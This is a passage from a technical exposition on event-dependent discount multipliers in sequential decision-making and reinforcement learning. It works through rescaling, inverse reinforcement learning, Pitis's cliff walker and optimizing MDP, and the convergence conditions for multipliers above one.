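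Small errors in the break-even probabilities can cause large errors in a multiplier. If the two figures for $b$ are each off by 0.01 in opposite directions, its estimated multiplier could be as low as 0.41 or as high as 0.60. A more valuable continuation makes the estimate less sensitive to these errors. The sequence $(b,a,a)$ has a break-even probability of 0.763, so $m(b)=(0.763-0.263)/1=0.5$, and the same errors change the estimate by only 0.02.

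Temporal indifference provides a more direct measurement. Let the two continuations be $h$ and nothing, and find the probability $q$ of the side with $e$ at which the agent is indifferent. Then

$$m(e)=\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

This takes one search per event and works even if the event's reward is 0, but the rewards have to be determined separately.

None of these methods tests whether the agent is memoryless. For the woman who likes variety, the algorithm would give an Italian dinner a multiplier of 0.3 and so rank (I, I) above (I, T), although she prefers (I, T). We would notice the mistake only by measuring the multiplier again with a Thai dinner as the continuation.

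### Sequences that start in different states

In the version with abstract events, the agent ranks all sequences together, so every multiplier has a definite value, except for events after which nothing matters. In the version with states, whether the multipliers have definite values depends on which comparisons we allow. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assume that the agent can compare sequences that start in different states, and that stopping at once is equally good in every state. Their proof that the multipliers are unique relies on the first assumption.

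Suppose instead that the agent compares only sequences that start in the same state, and keep the utility of stopping at 0 everywhere. Each state $s$ then has its own utility scale, and we can multiply that scale by any positive number $k(s)$ without changing a single preference. For an event $e$ that leads from $s$ to $s'$, the recursion becomes

$$k(s)\,u(e\cdot\tau)=k(s)\,r(e)+m(e)\frac{k(s)}{k(s')}\,\big[k(s')\,u(\tau)\big].$$

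So the reward changes from $r(e)$ to $k(s)\,r(e)$, and the multiplier from $m(e)$ to $m(e)\,k(s)/k(s')$. It is as if each state had its own currency and each multiplier included an exchange rate. Around a cycle the exchange rates cancel, because each $k$ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. The agent's choices therefore determine the product of the multipliers around any cycle, but not the individual multipliers.

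If the agent can get from every state to every other, rescaling can produce a single discount factor $\gamma$ exactly when the multipliers around every cycle of $n$ steps have the product $\gamma^n$. This condition is derived here, not taken from the papers discussed. It is necessary because rescaling doesn't change the product around a cycle. To see that it is sufficient, set $k=1$ in one state and multiply $k$ by $m(e)/\gamma$ with each step away from it. Every multiplier then becomes $\gamma$. Two routes to the same state give the same value of $k$, because adding the same return route to both produces two cycles that each satisfy the condition.

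For example, suppose a fisherman alternates between home and the sea. Going out has a multiplier of 1.2, coming back has a multiplier of 0.7, and each has a reward of 10. The product around the cycle is 0.84, so the single factor must be $\sqrt{0.84}\approx0.917$. We get this factor by keeping the scale at home unchanged and multiplying the scale at sea by $1.2/0.917\approx1.309$.

| | Original | Rescaled |
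|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for going out | 1.2 | 0.917 |
| Multiplier for coming back | 0.7 | 0.917 |
| Reward for going out | 10 | 10 |
| Reward for coming back | 10 | 13.09 |
| Starting at home: out, then back | 22 | 22 |
| Starting at sea: back, then out | 17 | 22.26 |

Rescaling the numbers changes none of his preferences at home or at sea, but it changes where he would rather start, which is at home under the original numbers and at sea under the rescaled ones.

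If the fisherman can also spend a season at home, that season is a cycle of one step, so his choices determine its multiplier. A multiplier of 0.917 would be consistent with a single factor, but 0.8 would rule one out, because the multipliers on the round trip would then need a product of 0.64 instead of 0.84. The version with abstract events is like a world with only one state, where every event is a cycle of one step. The condition therefore requires every multiplier to equal $\gamma$, as in the theorem about temporal indifference.

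Where the agent can't return to earlier states, we compare routes instead of cycles. Suppose the agent always begins in the same state. If one route to a later state takes $n$ steps and another takes $n'$, the product of the multipliers along the first divided by the product along the second must be $\gamma^{n-n'}$. The scenic road and the motorway lead from the same place to the same town in one step each, with multipliers of 0.1 and 1, so no rescaling can make them equal. If no two routes lead to the same state, as when each state includes the full history, every positive $\gamma$ works.

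Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that the problem does not arise without discounting. If the agent takes the route $\tau'$ from its starting state to $s$, the utility of a later sequence $\tau$ is $u(\tau'\cdot\tau)-u(\tau')$. Preferences from one starting state therefore determine all preferences between sequences that the agent can reach, including those with different starting points. With separate multipliers, the same subtraction gives $u(\tau)$ times the product of the multipliers along $\tau'$. We can then infer how the agent ranks continuations from $s$, but not how it ranks them against continuations from another state.

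### Choosing a starting point behind a veil

Pitis fixes the scales by having the agent choose between starting points from behind a veil of ignorance. The fisherman would have to say whether he would rather begin at home or at sea, and at what odds he would gamble between them. Pitis argues that for an artificial agent this choice isn't entirely hypothetical, because a designer can set the agent's internal state, which holds its beliefs about the past, to anything. If the designer is unsure which hardware state represents which history, choosing a setting amounts to choosing a lottery over starting points.

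One can object that nobody makes such choices. Pitis claims only that they are slightly less hypothetical than choices between lotteries over complete streams of outcomes. He also says the designer controls only the agent's internal state and not the outside world, so the designer can't choose whether the agent starts at home or at sea. A human fisherman has no designer whose preferences we could consult.

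Offering the fisherman a real gamble, such as a trip that might end at home or at sea, doesn't help either, because his choice would depend on the trip's multipliers as well as on what he expects at the end of it. Rescaling changes both, and the changes cancel. We therefore can't tell from any choice he makes from a given starting state whether the multiplier for going out is really 1.2 or 0.917. If we only want to predict his choices, we can use whichever numbers are convenient. To claim that going to sea makes him care more about what follows, we need the comparison behind the veil, and it seems best to treat his answer as a separate judgement, not something his choices have already revealed.

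### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Often we can't ask an agent about lotteries and can only watch what it does. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Most methods assume a single discount factor, but optimal behaviour doesn't show that there is one.

Pitis proves that for any $\gamma$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, some reward function makes the agent's optimal policy optimal under that factor. Let $U^*(s,x)$ be the agent's utility if it takes action $x$ in state $s$ and behaves optimally afterwards, and let $U^*(s')$ be its utility from the next state onwards. The reward is

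$$R(s,x)=U^*(s,x)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[U^*(s')].$$

With $\gamma=0$, for instance, each action's reward is its whole long-run value, so an agent that considers only the next reward still acts well. The formula gives the correct utility for the best policy but can misrank worse ones, as it did with two of the cliff walker's paths.

Even if we know the discount factor, different rewards can produce the same behaviour. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, changing the rewards from $r$ to

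$$r'=r-\Phi(s)+\gamma\,\Phi(s')$$

lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the agent's choice there stays the same. This change is called potential shaping. Lotteries rule out most of it by including the option of stopping, whose utility we set to 0 in every state.

Observing the agent under a second discount factor can remove much of the ambiguity, because a change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same under one factor usually alters it under another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose somewhat randomly but favour better actions. They show that behaviour under two distinct discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022)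 extends this to two or three experts who share a reward function but differ in their environments and discount factors. It also notes that observing policies can never determine the constant, since adding the same amount to every reward in an endless task changes no choice, whatever the discount factor.

Inferring rewards from choices is harder if the discount factors are unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers several experts who share a reward function but discount at different, unknown rates. If we assume the wrong rates, the reward functions that fit the experts' behaviour may not include the true one. In the paper's experiments, observing enough experts left only a small set of discount factors under which some reward function could explain all their behaviour.

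When discounting isn't exponential, we also need to know how the agent deals with its changes of mind. Skalse and Abate distinguish naïve, resolute and sophisticated agents. The woman who bought a gym membership and didn't use it is naïve. A resolute agent with the same rewards and discounting would have stuck to the plan and exercised, and a sophisticated one would have foreseen the change of mind and not bought the membership. If a woman doesn't join the gym, an observer can't tell whether she dislikes exercise or expects to change her mind about going.

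Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited data on an agent's behaviour may not determine its rewards well enough to predict what it would do under a different discount function. For example, suppose an agent chooses between a reward of $y$ now and a reward of $x$ one step later, which it weights by 0.5. It chooses somewhat randomly, with odds that depend only on the difference in value, $y-0.5x$. This difference is 1 both when $y=6$ and $x=10$ and when $y=1$ and $x=0$, so the agent behaves identically in the two cases. But with a discount factor of 0.9, it should wait in the first case, since the later reward is then worth 9 rather than 5, which is more than 6, and take the immediate reward in the second.

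The result covers all three kinds of agent and nearly every task that ends within a fixed number of steps. If the agent's weight on the next step differs from $\gamma$, then every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with $\gamma$. This makes it hard to infer from a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour what she would do if she were consistent. A single question about lotteries would distinguish the two cases in the example, because the agent would give up something for a chance of $x$ only in the first.

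Pitis suggests looking for both a reward and a multiplier for each action, instead of assuming one discount factor. The fisherman's two sets of numbers would then fit his behaviour equally well if he always chose the best option. If he sometimes chose a worse option, how often he did so could distinguish the two sets, provided that a given difference in value has the same effect on his choices at sea as at home. Suppose two options at sea differ in value by 1 on the original scale and by 1.309 on the rescaled one. If the odds of choosing the better option are $e$ raised to the difference in value, he chooses it about 2.7 times as often as the other on the original scale and 3.7 times as often on the rescaled one.

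## How event-dependent multipliers change what is chosen

A memoryless agent can ignore the past when it chooses, because past events scale the value of every continuation by the same factor. But when the agent chooses what comes before a fixed continuation $\tau$, it has to take $u(\tau)$ into account, because different events multiply that value by different amounts.

### Choosing before a common future

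Suppose the same continuation, with utility $F$, will follow either $e$ or $e'$. The agent prefers $e$ when

$$r(e)+m(e)F>r(e')+m(e')F.$$

In the running example, event $a$ has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.9, and event $b$ has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.5. We now add an event $c$ with a reward of 3 and a multiplier of 0.5. The table gives the utility of each event followed by the continuation.

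| First event | $F=-5$ | $F=-2.5$ | $F=0$ | $F=2.5$ | $F=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | −2.5 | −0.25 | 2 | 4.25 | 6.5 |
| $b$ | −1.5 | −0.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| $c$ | 0.5 | 1.75 | 3 | 4.25 | 5.5 |

The agent prefers $c$ to $a$ until $F$ reaches 2.5, and $a$ to $c$ beyond that. It switches from $b$ to $a$ at $F=-2.5$. But $c$ is worth 2 more than $b$ in every column, because they have the same multiplier and $F$ cancels. With a single discount factor, $F$ cancels for every pair of events, so the agent can choose the one with the higher reward.

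According to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, additivity lets an agent optimise each undecided part of a sequence separately and ignore the settled parts. An agent with unequal multipliers has to work backwards instead. It first finds the best ending, which it can do without knowing what will come before, and then uses the value of that ending to choose the previous event. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives the standard equation for this when the discount factor depends on the state, the action and the next state. The usual method applies if long-run discounting is strong enough for the values to converge.

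If the future is uncertain, $F$ is its expected utility. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the continuation is worth 10 or −10, whichever event the agent picks. Then $F=0$ and the agent picks $c$, for an expected utility of 3. If the agent could see the result before choosing, it would pick $a$ before the good continuation, for a utility of 11, and $c$ before the bad one, for −2. That averages 4.5, so seeing the result early is worth 1.5 to the agent. An agent with a single discount factor would pick $c$ either way, so it would gain nothing from seeing the result early.

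### Seeking out large and small multipliers

The agent would give up as much as $(m(e)-m(e'))F$ in reward to have the multiplier of $e$ instead of that of $e'$. The multiplier of $a$ is worth 4 more than that of $c$ before a future worth 10, and 4 less before a future worth −10. The agent therefore has a reason to seek events that magnify a good future or shrink a bad one. It may even want to end a bad future, since a terminal event with a reward of −5 is better than going on to a future worth −10.

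*The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (Becker and Mulligan, 1997) models a consumer who works to reduce her discount on future utilities, and examines how wealth, mortality and addictions affect her patience. In terms of multipliers, this effort raises the multiplier on her future utilities, so it benefits her more when she has more to look forward to and makes her worse off if her future is bad.

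Whether the incentive is sensible depends on what the multiplier represents. If it represents duration, the incentive is to reach good things sooner and put off bad ones, as in ordinary discounting. For the woman choosing between a one-year and a seven-year posting, with multipliers of 0.905 and 0.497, a later loss of 10 counts as −9.05 after the short posting and −4.97 after the long one. If the loss will follow either posting, she therefore has a reason to take the long one. If the multiplier represents the chance of survival, the agent avoids danger when it has a good future and accepts danger when its future is worse than death. This is also reasonable if a negative $F$ means that the agent would rather be dead.

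Events that make an agent care more are harder to interpret. The woman whose daughter may join her business has a multiplier of 2 for that event, so she has a reason to want her daughter there if the business will succeed and not if it will fail. She might instead be offered a pill that only doubled the strength of her feelings about everything that followed. If she is indifferent to taking it, even before a success, its multiplier is 1, however strongly she would feel afterwards. Setting it at 2 because her feelings double would wrongly give her a reason to want the pill before a success. The multiplier describes how she ranks the sequences beforehand. Her later choices can't reveal it, because doubling all the remaining utilities wouldn't change those choices.

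A multiplier chosen with only good futures in mind can also favour the event it was meant to discourage. Suppose a delivery company wants its planning software to avoid minor collisions, and gives a collision a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.5. When the rest of the day is worth 10, a collision lowers the total by 5, as intended. When the van is running late and the rest of the day is worth −10 in penalties, a collision raises the total by 5, so the best plan includes one. This would be correct if a collision cancelled half of the penalties. If the penalties are still due, the multiplier is a mistake, and the company should use a negative reward and a multiplier of 1.

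### Adding a constant to every reward

The sign of $F$ depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies. With a single discount factor, adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking of sequences of different lengths, but sequences of the same length all gain the same amount. With unequal multipliers, this is no longer true. In the example,

$$u(c,a)=3+0.5\times2=4.0,\qquad u(a,a)=2+0.9\times2=3.8,$$

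so the agent prefers $(c,a)$. If we add 1 to every reward, the order reverses:

$$u(c,a)=4+0.5\times3=5.5,\qquad u(a,a)=3+0.9\times3=5.7.$$

In general, adding $k$ to every reward raises the utility of a sequence by

$$k\,\big(1+m(e_1)+m(e_1)m(e_2)+\dots+m(e_1)\cdots m(e_{n-1})\big).$$

This comes to $1.5k$ for $(c,a)$ and $1.9k$ for $(a,a)$, so the preference changes once $k$ exceeds 0.5. If the multipliers are chances of survival, 1.5 and 1.9 are the numbers of events the agent can expect to live through. Both sequences have two events, but the second is less likely to happen after $c$ than after $a$.

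If we add $k(1-m(e))$ to the reward of each event and also give the agent $k$ at the end of the sequence, weighted by all the earlier multipliers, every sequence gains exactly $k$, so their ranking doesn't change. For $k=10$, this adds 1 to the reward of $a$ and 5 to the reward of $c$. With a single factor, the addition is the same for every event, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking either, as long as we also add the corresponding reward at the end.

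Whether an agent avoids or seeks its own death can depend on such a constant. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a theoretical agent that knows its environment exactly. The probabilities of what it will observe next can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the chance that it dies, after which it observes and does nothing. They prove that dying is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of 0 forever. If all rewards are at least 0, the agent therefore never takes an action that leads to certain death when another action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it always takes a fatal action when one is available. Subtracting 1 from rewards that range from 0 to 1 can therefore turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

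Martin and colleagues find this surprising because such a shift normally has no effect. In the usual setting every option continues forever, so adding a constant to every reward changes the value of all options by the same amount. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shifts rewards in this way to help a program find a good policy faster without changing which policy is best. Death is different because its reward stays at 0 when the others shift. If its reward shifted too, the agent's behaviour would not change.

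The same problem arises when researchers infer rewards from people's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers scores for how much worse each action is than the best one available, and points out that adding a constant to all the learned scores leaves their fit to people's judgements unchanged. If someone then uses the scores as rewards in tasks of varying length, this arbitrary constant can determine whether finishing is desirable. The paper proposes treating the time after a task as an endless series of steps with a reward of 0, and including some of these steps in the comparisons.

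This determines the constant, but only if we assume that people value the time after a task at 0. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that this may be wrong if finishing frees the agent for other rewarding tasks. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) instead treats the value of the ending as an adjustable setting. It is lower when rewards are positive, so that the agent avoids the end, and higher when they are negative, so that the agent hurries there. This can produce the intended behaviour in a particular task. But the value of stopping is itself a preference, and we can ask about it directly by offering a choice between stopping and a lottery over ways of continuing.

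### The cliff walker

Pitis's cliff walker, who can stay on her path or jump down one level at each step, is a case in which the effect of waiting varies so much from place to place that no fixed discount factor fits. Her utilities are:

- Staying forever is worth 50 on the high path, 0 on the middle path and 100 on the low path.
- From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and staying for one step before jumping is worth 70.
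- From the high path, jumping down twice in a row is worth 70, and staying for one step before doing so is worth 60.

Suppose there is a fixed factor $\gamma$ below 1, and let $R_H$ and $R_M$ be the rewards for staying one step on the high and middle paths. The last two items in the list require

$$60=R_H+70\gamma,\qquad 70=R_M+80\gamma.$$

Staying forever is worth the one-step reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so the middle path exceeds the high path by

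$$\frac{R_M-R_H}{1-\gamma}=\frac{(70-80\gamma)-(60-70\gamma)}{1-\gamma}=\frac{10-10\gamma}{1-\gamma}=10.$$

Whatever $\gamma$ is, staying on the middle path comes out 10 better than staying on the high path, whereas the walker considers it 50 worse. With $\gamma=0.9$, the high path is worth −30 and the middle path −20. (The main text of the paper lists the paths in an order that suggests the −30 belongs to the low path. The supplement makes clear that it belongs to the high path, and the low path keeps its utility of 100.)

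The values are easy to fit if each path has its own multiplier. On the high path, staying one step reduces the value of a future worth 70 to 60 and leaves a future worth 50 unchanged. The multiplier must be $(60-50)/(70-50)=0.5$, which gives a reward of 25. On the middle path, staying one step reduces 80 to 70 and leaves 0 unchanged, so the multiplier is 0.875 and the reward is 0. The table shows what happens when the walker delays her first jump and then goes straight down to the low path.

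| Steps before the first jump | High path, true utility | High path, $\gamma=0.9$ | Middle path, true utility | Middle path, $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 55 | 51 | 61.25 | 61 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 42.9 | 53.59 | 52.9 |
| never jumps | 50 | −30 | 0 | −20 |

The first step of waiting costs 10 on either path. On the high path, each further step costs half as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds 20. On the middle path, the cost falls by an eighth at each step, and the total approaches 80. With a fixed discount factor, the cost falls at the same rate on both paths.

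The example rules out a fixed factor even if we discard every comparison between starting points. The reversal depends on comparing a start on the high path with a start on the middle one, a choice the walker never faces. But each of the two multipliers comes from comparing plans that start on the same path. Rescaling the utilities on each path can't make the multipliers equal, because staying on a path is a cycle of one step.

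### The optimizing MDP

The rewards behind the $\gamma=0.9$ columns give the walker's best plan its correct value from every path. Pitis calls a model with such rewards the "optimizing MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of reinforcement learning, with rewards that depend on the state and the action and one fixed discount factor.

Such a model exists for any $\gamma$ below 1, by the same formula that recovers rewards from optimal behaviour. The reward of an action is the part of its long-run utility $U^*(s,x)$ that the discounted future doesn't account for:

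$$R(s,x)=U^*(s,x)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[U^*(s')].$$

Adding the discounted future back gives $U^*(s,x)$ again. So each action, followed by the best policy, has the same value in the model as for the agent, and the best action in each state does not change. The rewards are also unique for a given $\gamma$, since any others would give some action the wrong value.

On the cliff, the best plan is to get down to the low path as fast as possible. This plan is worth 70 from the high path, 80 from the middle and 100 from the low. With $\gamma=0.9$, the reward for staying on the low path is therefore $100-0.9\times100=10$. The reward for jumping from the middle path to the low is $80-0.9\times100=-10$, and from the high path to the middle it is $70-0.9\times80=-2$. The reward for staying put is −3 on the high path and −2 on the middle.

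These rewards also give the correct value to a plan with one mistake at the start, such as waiting one step and then jumping. They give the wrong value when the walker makes another mistake later. On the high path, she loses 10 at each step she waits and discounts later losses by 0.5 per step, so waiting forever loses her $10/(1-0.5)=20$. On the middle path, she discounts by 0.875 per step, so the loss is $10/(1-0.875)=80$. The model discounts by 0.9 on both paths and gets a loss of $10/(1-0.9)=100$ for each. Subtracting this loss lowers the high path from 70 to −30 and the middle path from 80 to −20.

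For any finite number of states, Pitis derives how far a policy's values in the model, $\mathbf v$, differ from its true utilities, $\mathbf u$. His result amounts to

$$\mathbf v-\mathbf u=\mathbf S\,\mathbf D\,\mathbf T\,\mathbf g.$$

Here $\mathbf g$ is how far the policy falls short of the best one according to the model, and $\mathbf T$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy. The diagonal of $\mathbf D$ contains the true multipliers minus $\gamma$. The matrix $\mathbf S=(\mathbf I-\mathbf\Gamma\mathbf T)^{-1}$, where $\mathbf\Gamma$ has the true multipliers on its diagonal, adds up the errors from all later steps, weighted by those multipliers. If $\mathbf D$ or $\mathbf g$ is zero, the model is exact. For staying on the high path, the formula gives $2\times(-0.4)\times100=-80$, which is the difference between −30 and 50.

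If no multiplier exceeds $\gamma$, the model can only underrate a policy. Pitis notes that we can't always meet this condition, since some multipliers may be greater than 1. Meeting it also doesn't ensure that the model ranks policies correctly. In his supplement, none of the multipliers for the cliff exceeds 0.9, yet the model with $\gamma=0.9$ still ranks the two paths in the wrong order.

The mistake can affect a choice the walker actually faces. Suppose she is on the high path and doesn't know she can jump from the middle path to the low one. She can stay where she is forever, which is worth 50, or jump to the middle path and stay there. In Pitis's supplement, the jump has a reward of −2 and a multiplier of 0.9, so jumping is worth $-2+0.9\times0=-2$. In the model, staying is worth −30 and jumping is worth $-2+0.9\times(-20)=-20$. If she uses the model, she will jump and end up 52 worse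 off than if she had stayed. Changing $\gamma$ doesn't help, because jumping comes out ahead by 10 in the model for every $\gamma$.

An agent that finds the best policy never has to rely on these comparisons, but Pitis doubts that we can count on agents finding it. Humans are the only general-purpose agents he knows of, and they often fall short of the best policy. He suggests that every intelligent agent may fall short when preferences are complex enough. An agent can then do better in the model but worse by its true preferences. The walker who jumps reduces her shortfall in the model from 100 to 90, while her true loss rises from 20 to 72. Pitis had hoped that the two would tend to improve together, and the formula supports this in the sense that the error vanishes as the policy approaches the best one.

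This is a reason to want rewards to do more than make the right policy optimal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that it is easy to make any policy optimal if it always takes the same action in the same state, by giving a reward of 1 for that action and −1 for every other. Such rewards reveal little about how bad the alternatives are. Shakerinava and colleagues say that one of the main advantages of deriving rewards from expected utility is that suboptimal policies can be compared reliably.

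To avoid the reversals, Pitis proposes either keeping a separate multiplier for each action or having the agent choose a goal first and then use an ordinary model with a fixed discount factor to plan how to reach it. Under the second approach, the walker would compare getting to the low path, at 70, with staying on the high path, at 50, and use the model only to plan the jumps. She would need accurate utilities for the goals, which Pitis thinks should be easier than having them for every detailed plan. The model can still misrank plans that fall short of the chosen goal.

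## Endless sequences and multipliers above one

The cliff walker can stay on her path forever, but the theorems about memorylessness and temporal indifference cover only finite sequences and don't restrict how an agent ranks endless ones. Suppose an agent values every sequence by a discounted sum with $\gamma=0.9$, but adds a bonus of 100 if the sequence contains infinitely many Italian dinners. This agent satisfies every axiom, because the bonus never applies to a finite sequence.

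Chance adds a second difficulty because a policy with a coin flip at every step spreads its probability over infinitely many endless sequences, while the lotteries in the theorems contain only finitely many sequences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest extending the theory with Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If every possible sequence in a lottery is at least as good as a given alternative, the lottery must be at least as good too, and likewise for "at most as good". This principle concerns lotteries, so we still need a rule that connects endless sequences to finite ones.

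### From finite sequences to endless ones

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an endless sequence as the limit of the utilities of its first $n$ events. They assume that this limit has an expected value for every policy and every starting state, but they don't derive that assumption from the agent's preferences.

Pitis adds an axiom instead, called horizon continuity. Let $\Pi_n\Omega$ be the plan of following policy $\Pi$ for $n$ steps and policy $\Omega$ from then on. The axiom requires that

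$$U(s,\Pi_n\Omega)\to U(s,\Pi)\quad\text{as } n\to\infty,$$

so what the agent plans to do after a distant date makes less and less difference. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a switch after 100 steps changes the total by at most $10\times0.9^{100}\approx0.0003$. The bonus for endless Italian dinners violates the axiom, because a plan that eventually switches to Thai food never earns it, however late the switch.

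Pitis compares this axiom to countable transitivity, which Matthew Sobel proposed in 1975. (Bowling and colleagues swap the attributions of the two conditions.) Ordinary transitivity lets an agent combine finitely many comparisons, and the countable version, as its name suggests, extends this to infinitely many. Such an axiom is needed to show that an agent with an optimal plan can use the same rule at every step. Suppose an optimal plan $\Pi$ begins with the rule $\pi$. After one step, starting $\Pi$ afresh is at least as good as continuing it, so using $\pi$ once and then starting $\Pi$ is at least as good as $\Pi$. Repeating the argument shows the same for using $\pi$ any finite number of times before starting $\Pi$. We need horizon continuity, or something like it, to conclude that using $\pi$ forever is as good too.

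Bowling and colleagues avoid limits. In their account, an agent weakly prefers one policy to another if there is some step $N$ such that, for every $n\ge N$, it weakly prefers what the first policy delivers in $n$ steps. We can call this the "eventually better" rule. It gives different answers from a comparison of limits:

| Rewards under two policies | Comparing limits | "Eventually better" rule |
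|---|---|---|
| 2 per step, or 1 per step, with $\gamma=1$ | both infinite | 2 per step is better |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, …, or 0, 1, −1, 1, …, with $\gamma=1$ | neither limit exists | no ranking |
| 10 at once and then 0, or 1 per step, with $\gamma=0.9$ | equal | 10 at once is better |

In the second row, the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1, so the lead changes at every step. The agent can't rank the two policies even though its preferences between finite lotteries are complete. In the third row, the reward of 1 per step comes to $10(1-0.9^n)$ after $n$ steps, which is always less than 10, so the rule's ranking depends on a difference that vanishes in the limit. The rule has the advantage of covering undiscounted tasks with no end, including those judged by average reward per step.

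### The argument that no multiplier exceeds 1

Bowling and colleagues simply restrict multipliers to numbers from 0 to 1, whereas Meyer and Epstein, who derived much the same recursion as Pitis, had an argument for the upper limit. As Pitis reconstructs it, the argument has three premises:

- Every endless sequence has a utility, and these utilities all lie between some fixed bounds.
- The agent has preferences over all sequences, whatever events they contain and in whatever order.
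- At least one sequence $\tau$ has a utility other than 0.

Suppose some event $e$ has a multiplier above 1. By the second premise, the agent must be able to evaluate $e$ repeated forever. If $r(e)$ isn't 0, the sum $r(e)(1+m(e)+m(e)^2+\dots)$ diverges, so $r(e)$ must be 0. Placing $e$ before $\tau$ $n$ times then gives a utility of $m(e)^n u(\tau)$, which grows without bound as $n$ increases. This contradicts the first premise, so no multiplier exceeds 1.

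We can shorten the argument by comparing two sequences $x\succ y$. Putting $e$ before both $n$ times multiplies the difference in their utilities by $m(e)^n$. With a multiplier of 1.2, a difference of 1 grows to about 6.2 after ten repetitions and 83 million after a hundred. This version doesn't require a separate step about the reward of $e$, and it also works for finite sequences if their utilities are bounded.

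Boundedness is a strong premise. It rules out even an ordinary undiscounted sum, since an event with a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1 has a utility of $n$ when repeated $n$ times. The usual argument for it uses lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. If utilities have no upper bound, we can construct a lottery that, for each $k=1,2,3,\dots$, gives a sequence worth at least $2^k$ with probability $1/2^k$. Each outcome adds at least 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. This problem does not arise for an agent that considers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

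Pitis objects mainly to the second premise. A chess player has no reason to evaluate a game in which White plays the pawn move e4 over and over, because the rules make it impossible. Likewise, an event with a multiplier above 1 may not be repeatable. The woman whose daughter joins her business has a multiplier of 2 for that event. If her daughter can join only once, the multiplier can double the value of the future once but can't make it grow without limit.

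This reply doesn't cover events that can repeat, but Pitis has an example of those as well. Suppose the cliff walker tries to stay on the high path, with a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 1.2, but half the time she slips down to the middle path, where her best plan is worth 80. The value $U$ of always trying to stay satisfies

$$U=25+1.2\,(0.5\,U+0.5\times80),$$

so $U=182.5$. She could stay on the high path for any number of steps, and the discounted rewards along that path have no upper bound. But her chance of staying halves at each step, so the expected weight on later rewards there shrinks by a factor of $1.2\times0.5=0.6$. In this case it is boundedness that fails, and expected utility stays finite anyway.

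In the second example, if the walker slipped only a tenth of the time, the factor would be $1.2\times0.9=1.08$, and the value of trying to stay would be infinite. Whether her multiplier is acceptable therefore depends on how slippery the path is as well as on what she wants. Bowling and colleagues hope to settle an agent's preferences before knowing how its environment works. For anyone with that aim, this dependence is a reason to keep the upper limit for events that can repeat, but not to impose it on events that can happen only once.

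### A cycle with one multiplier above 1

The fisherman who alternates between home and the sea has a multiplier of 1.2 for going out and 0.7 for coming back. Suppose he continues forever and each trip has a reward of 1. Let $V_H$ be the value of starting at home and $V_S$ the value of starting at sea. Then

$$V_H=1+1.2\,V_S,\qquad V_S=1+0.7\,V_H.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $V_H=2.2+0.84\,V_H$, so $V_H=2.2/0.16=13.75$ and $V_S=1+0.7\times13.75=10.625$. The first round trip is worth 2.2 to him, and each later one is worth 0.84 times as much as the one before. Whether the sum converges depends only on 0.84, the product of the two multipliers, and rescaling the utilities at sea doesn't change this product.

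If we replace 0.7 with 0.9, the product becomes 1.08 and each round trip counts for more than the last, so the sum diverges. Ten round trips are worth about 32 and a hundred are worth about 60,000. The two equations still have a solution, $V_H=-27.5$ and $V_S=-23.75$, but a stream of positive rewards can't have a negative value. We therefore have to check that the sum converges before we treat a solution of the recursion as its value.

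### The condition for finitely many states

For a policy in a world with finitely many states, we can make this check with a matrix. Let $\mathbf B$ have a row and a column for each state, and let the entry for $s$ and $s'$ be the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ times the multiplier of that move. If $\mathbf r$ lists the expected reward in each state, applying the recursion repeatedly gives

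$$\mathbf v=\mathbf r+\mathbf B\mathbf r+\mathbf B^2\mathbf r+\dots$$

The entries of $\mathbf B^n$ are the expected products of $n$ successive multipliers, separated by where the agent ends up. The sum converges for every choice of rewards exactly when $\mathbf B^n\to\mathbf 0$. This happens when the spectral radius of $\mathbf B$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which the weight on the future changes per step in the long run. For the fisherman,

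$$\mathbf B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1.2\\0.7&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf B^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.84&0\\0&0.84\end{pmatrix},$$

so the spectral radius is $\sqrt{0.84}\approx0.917$. With 0.9 in place of 0.7 it is $\sqrt{1.08}\approx1.039$.

Pitis derives the condition from horizon continuity. Let $\mathbf u^{\pi}$ list the utilities of following $\pi$ from each state. Following $\pi$ for $n$ steps and then switching to $\Omega$ changes these utilities by

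$$\mathbf u^{\pi_n\Omega}-\mathbf u^{\pi}=\mathbf B^n(\mathbf u^{\Omega}-\mathbf u^{\pi}).$$

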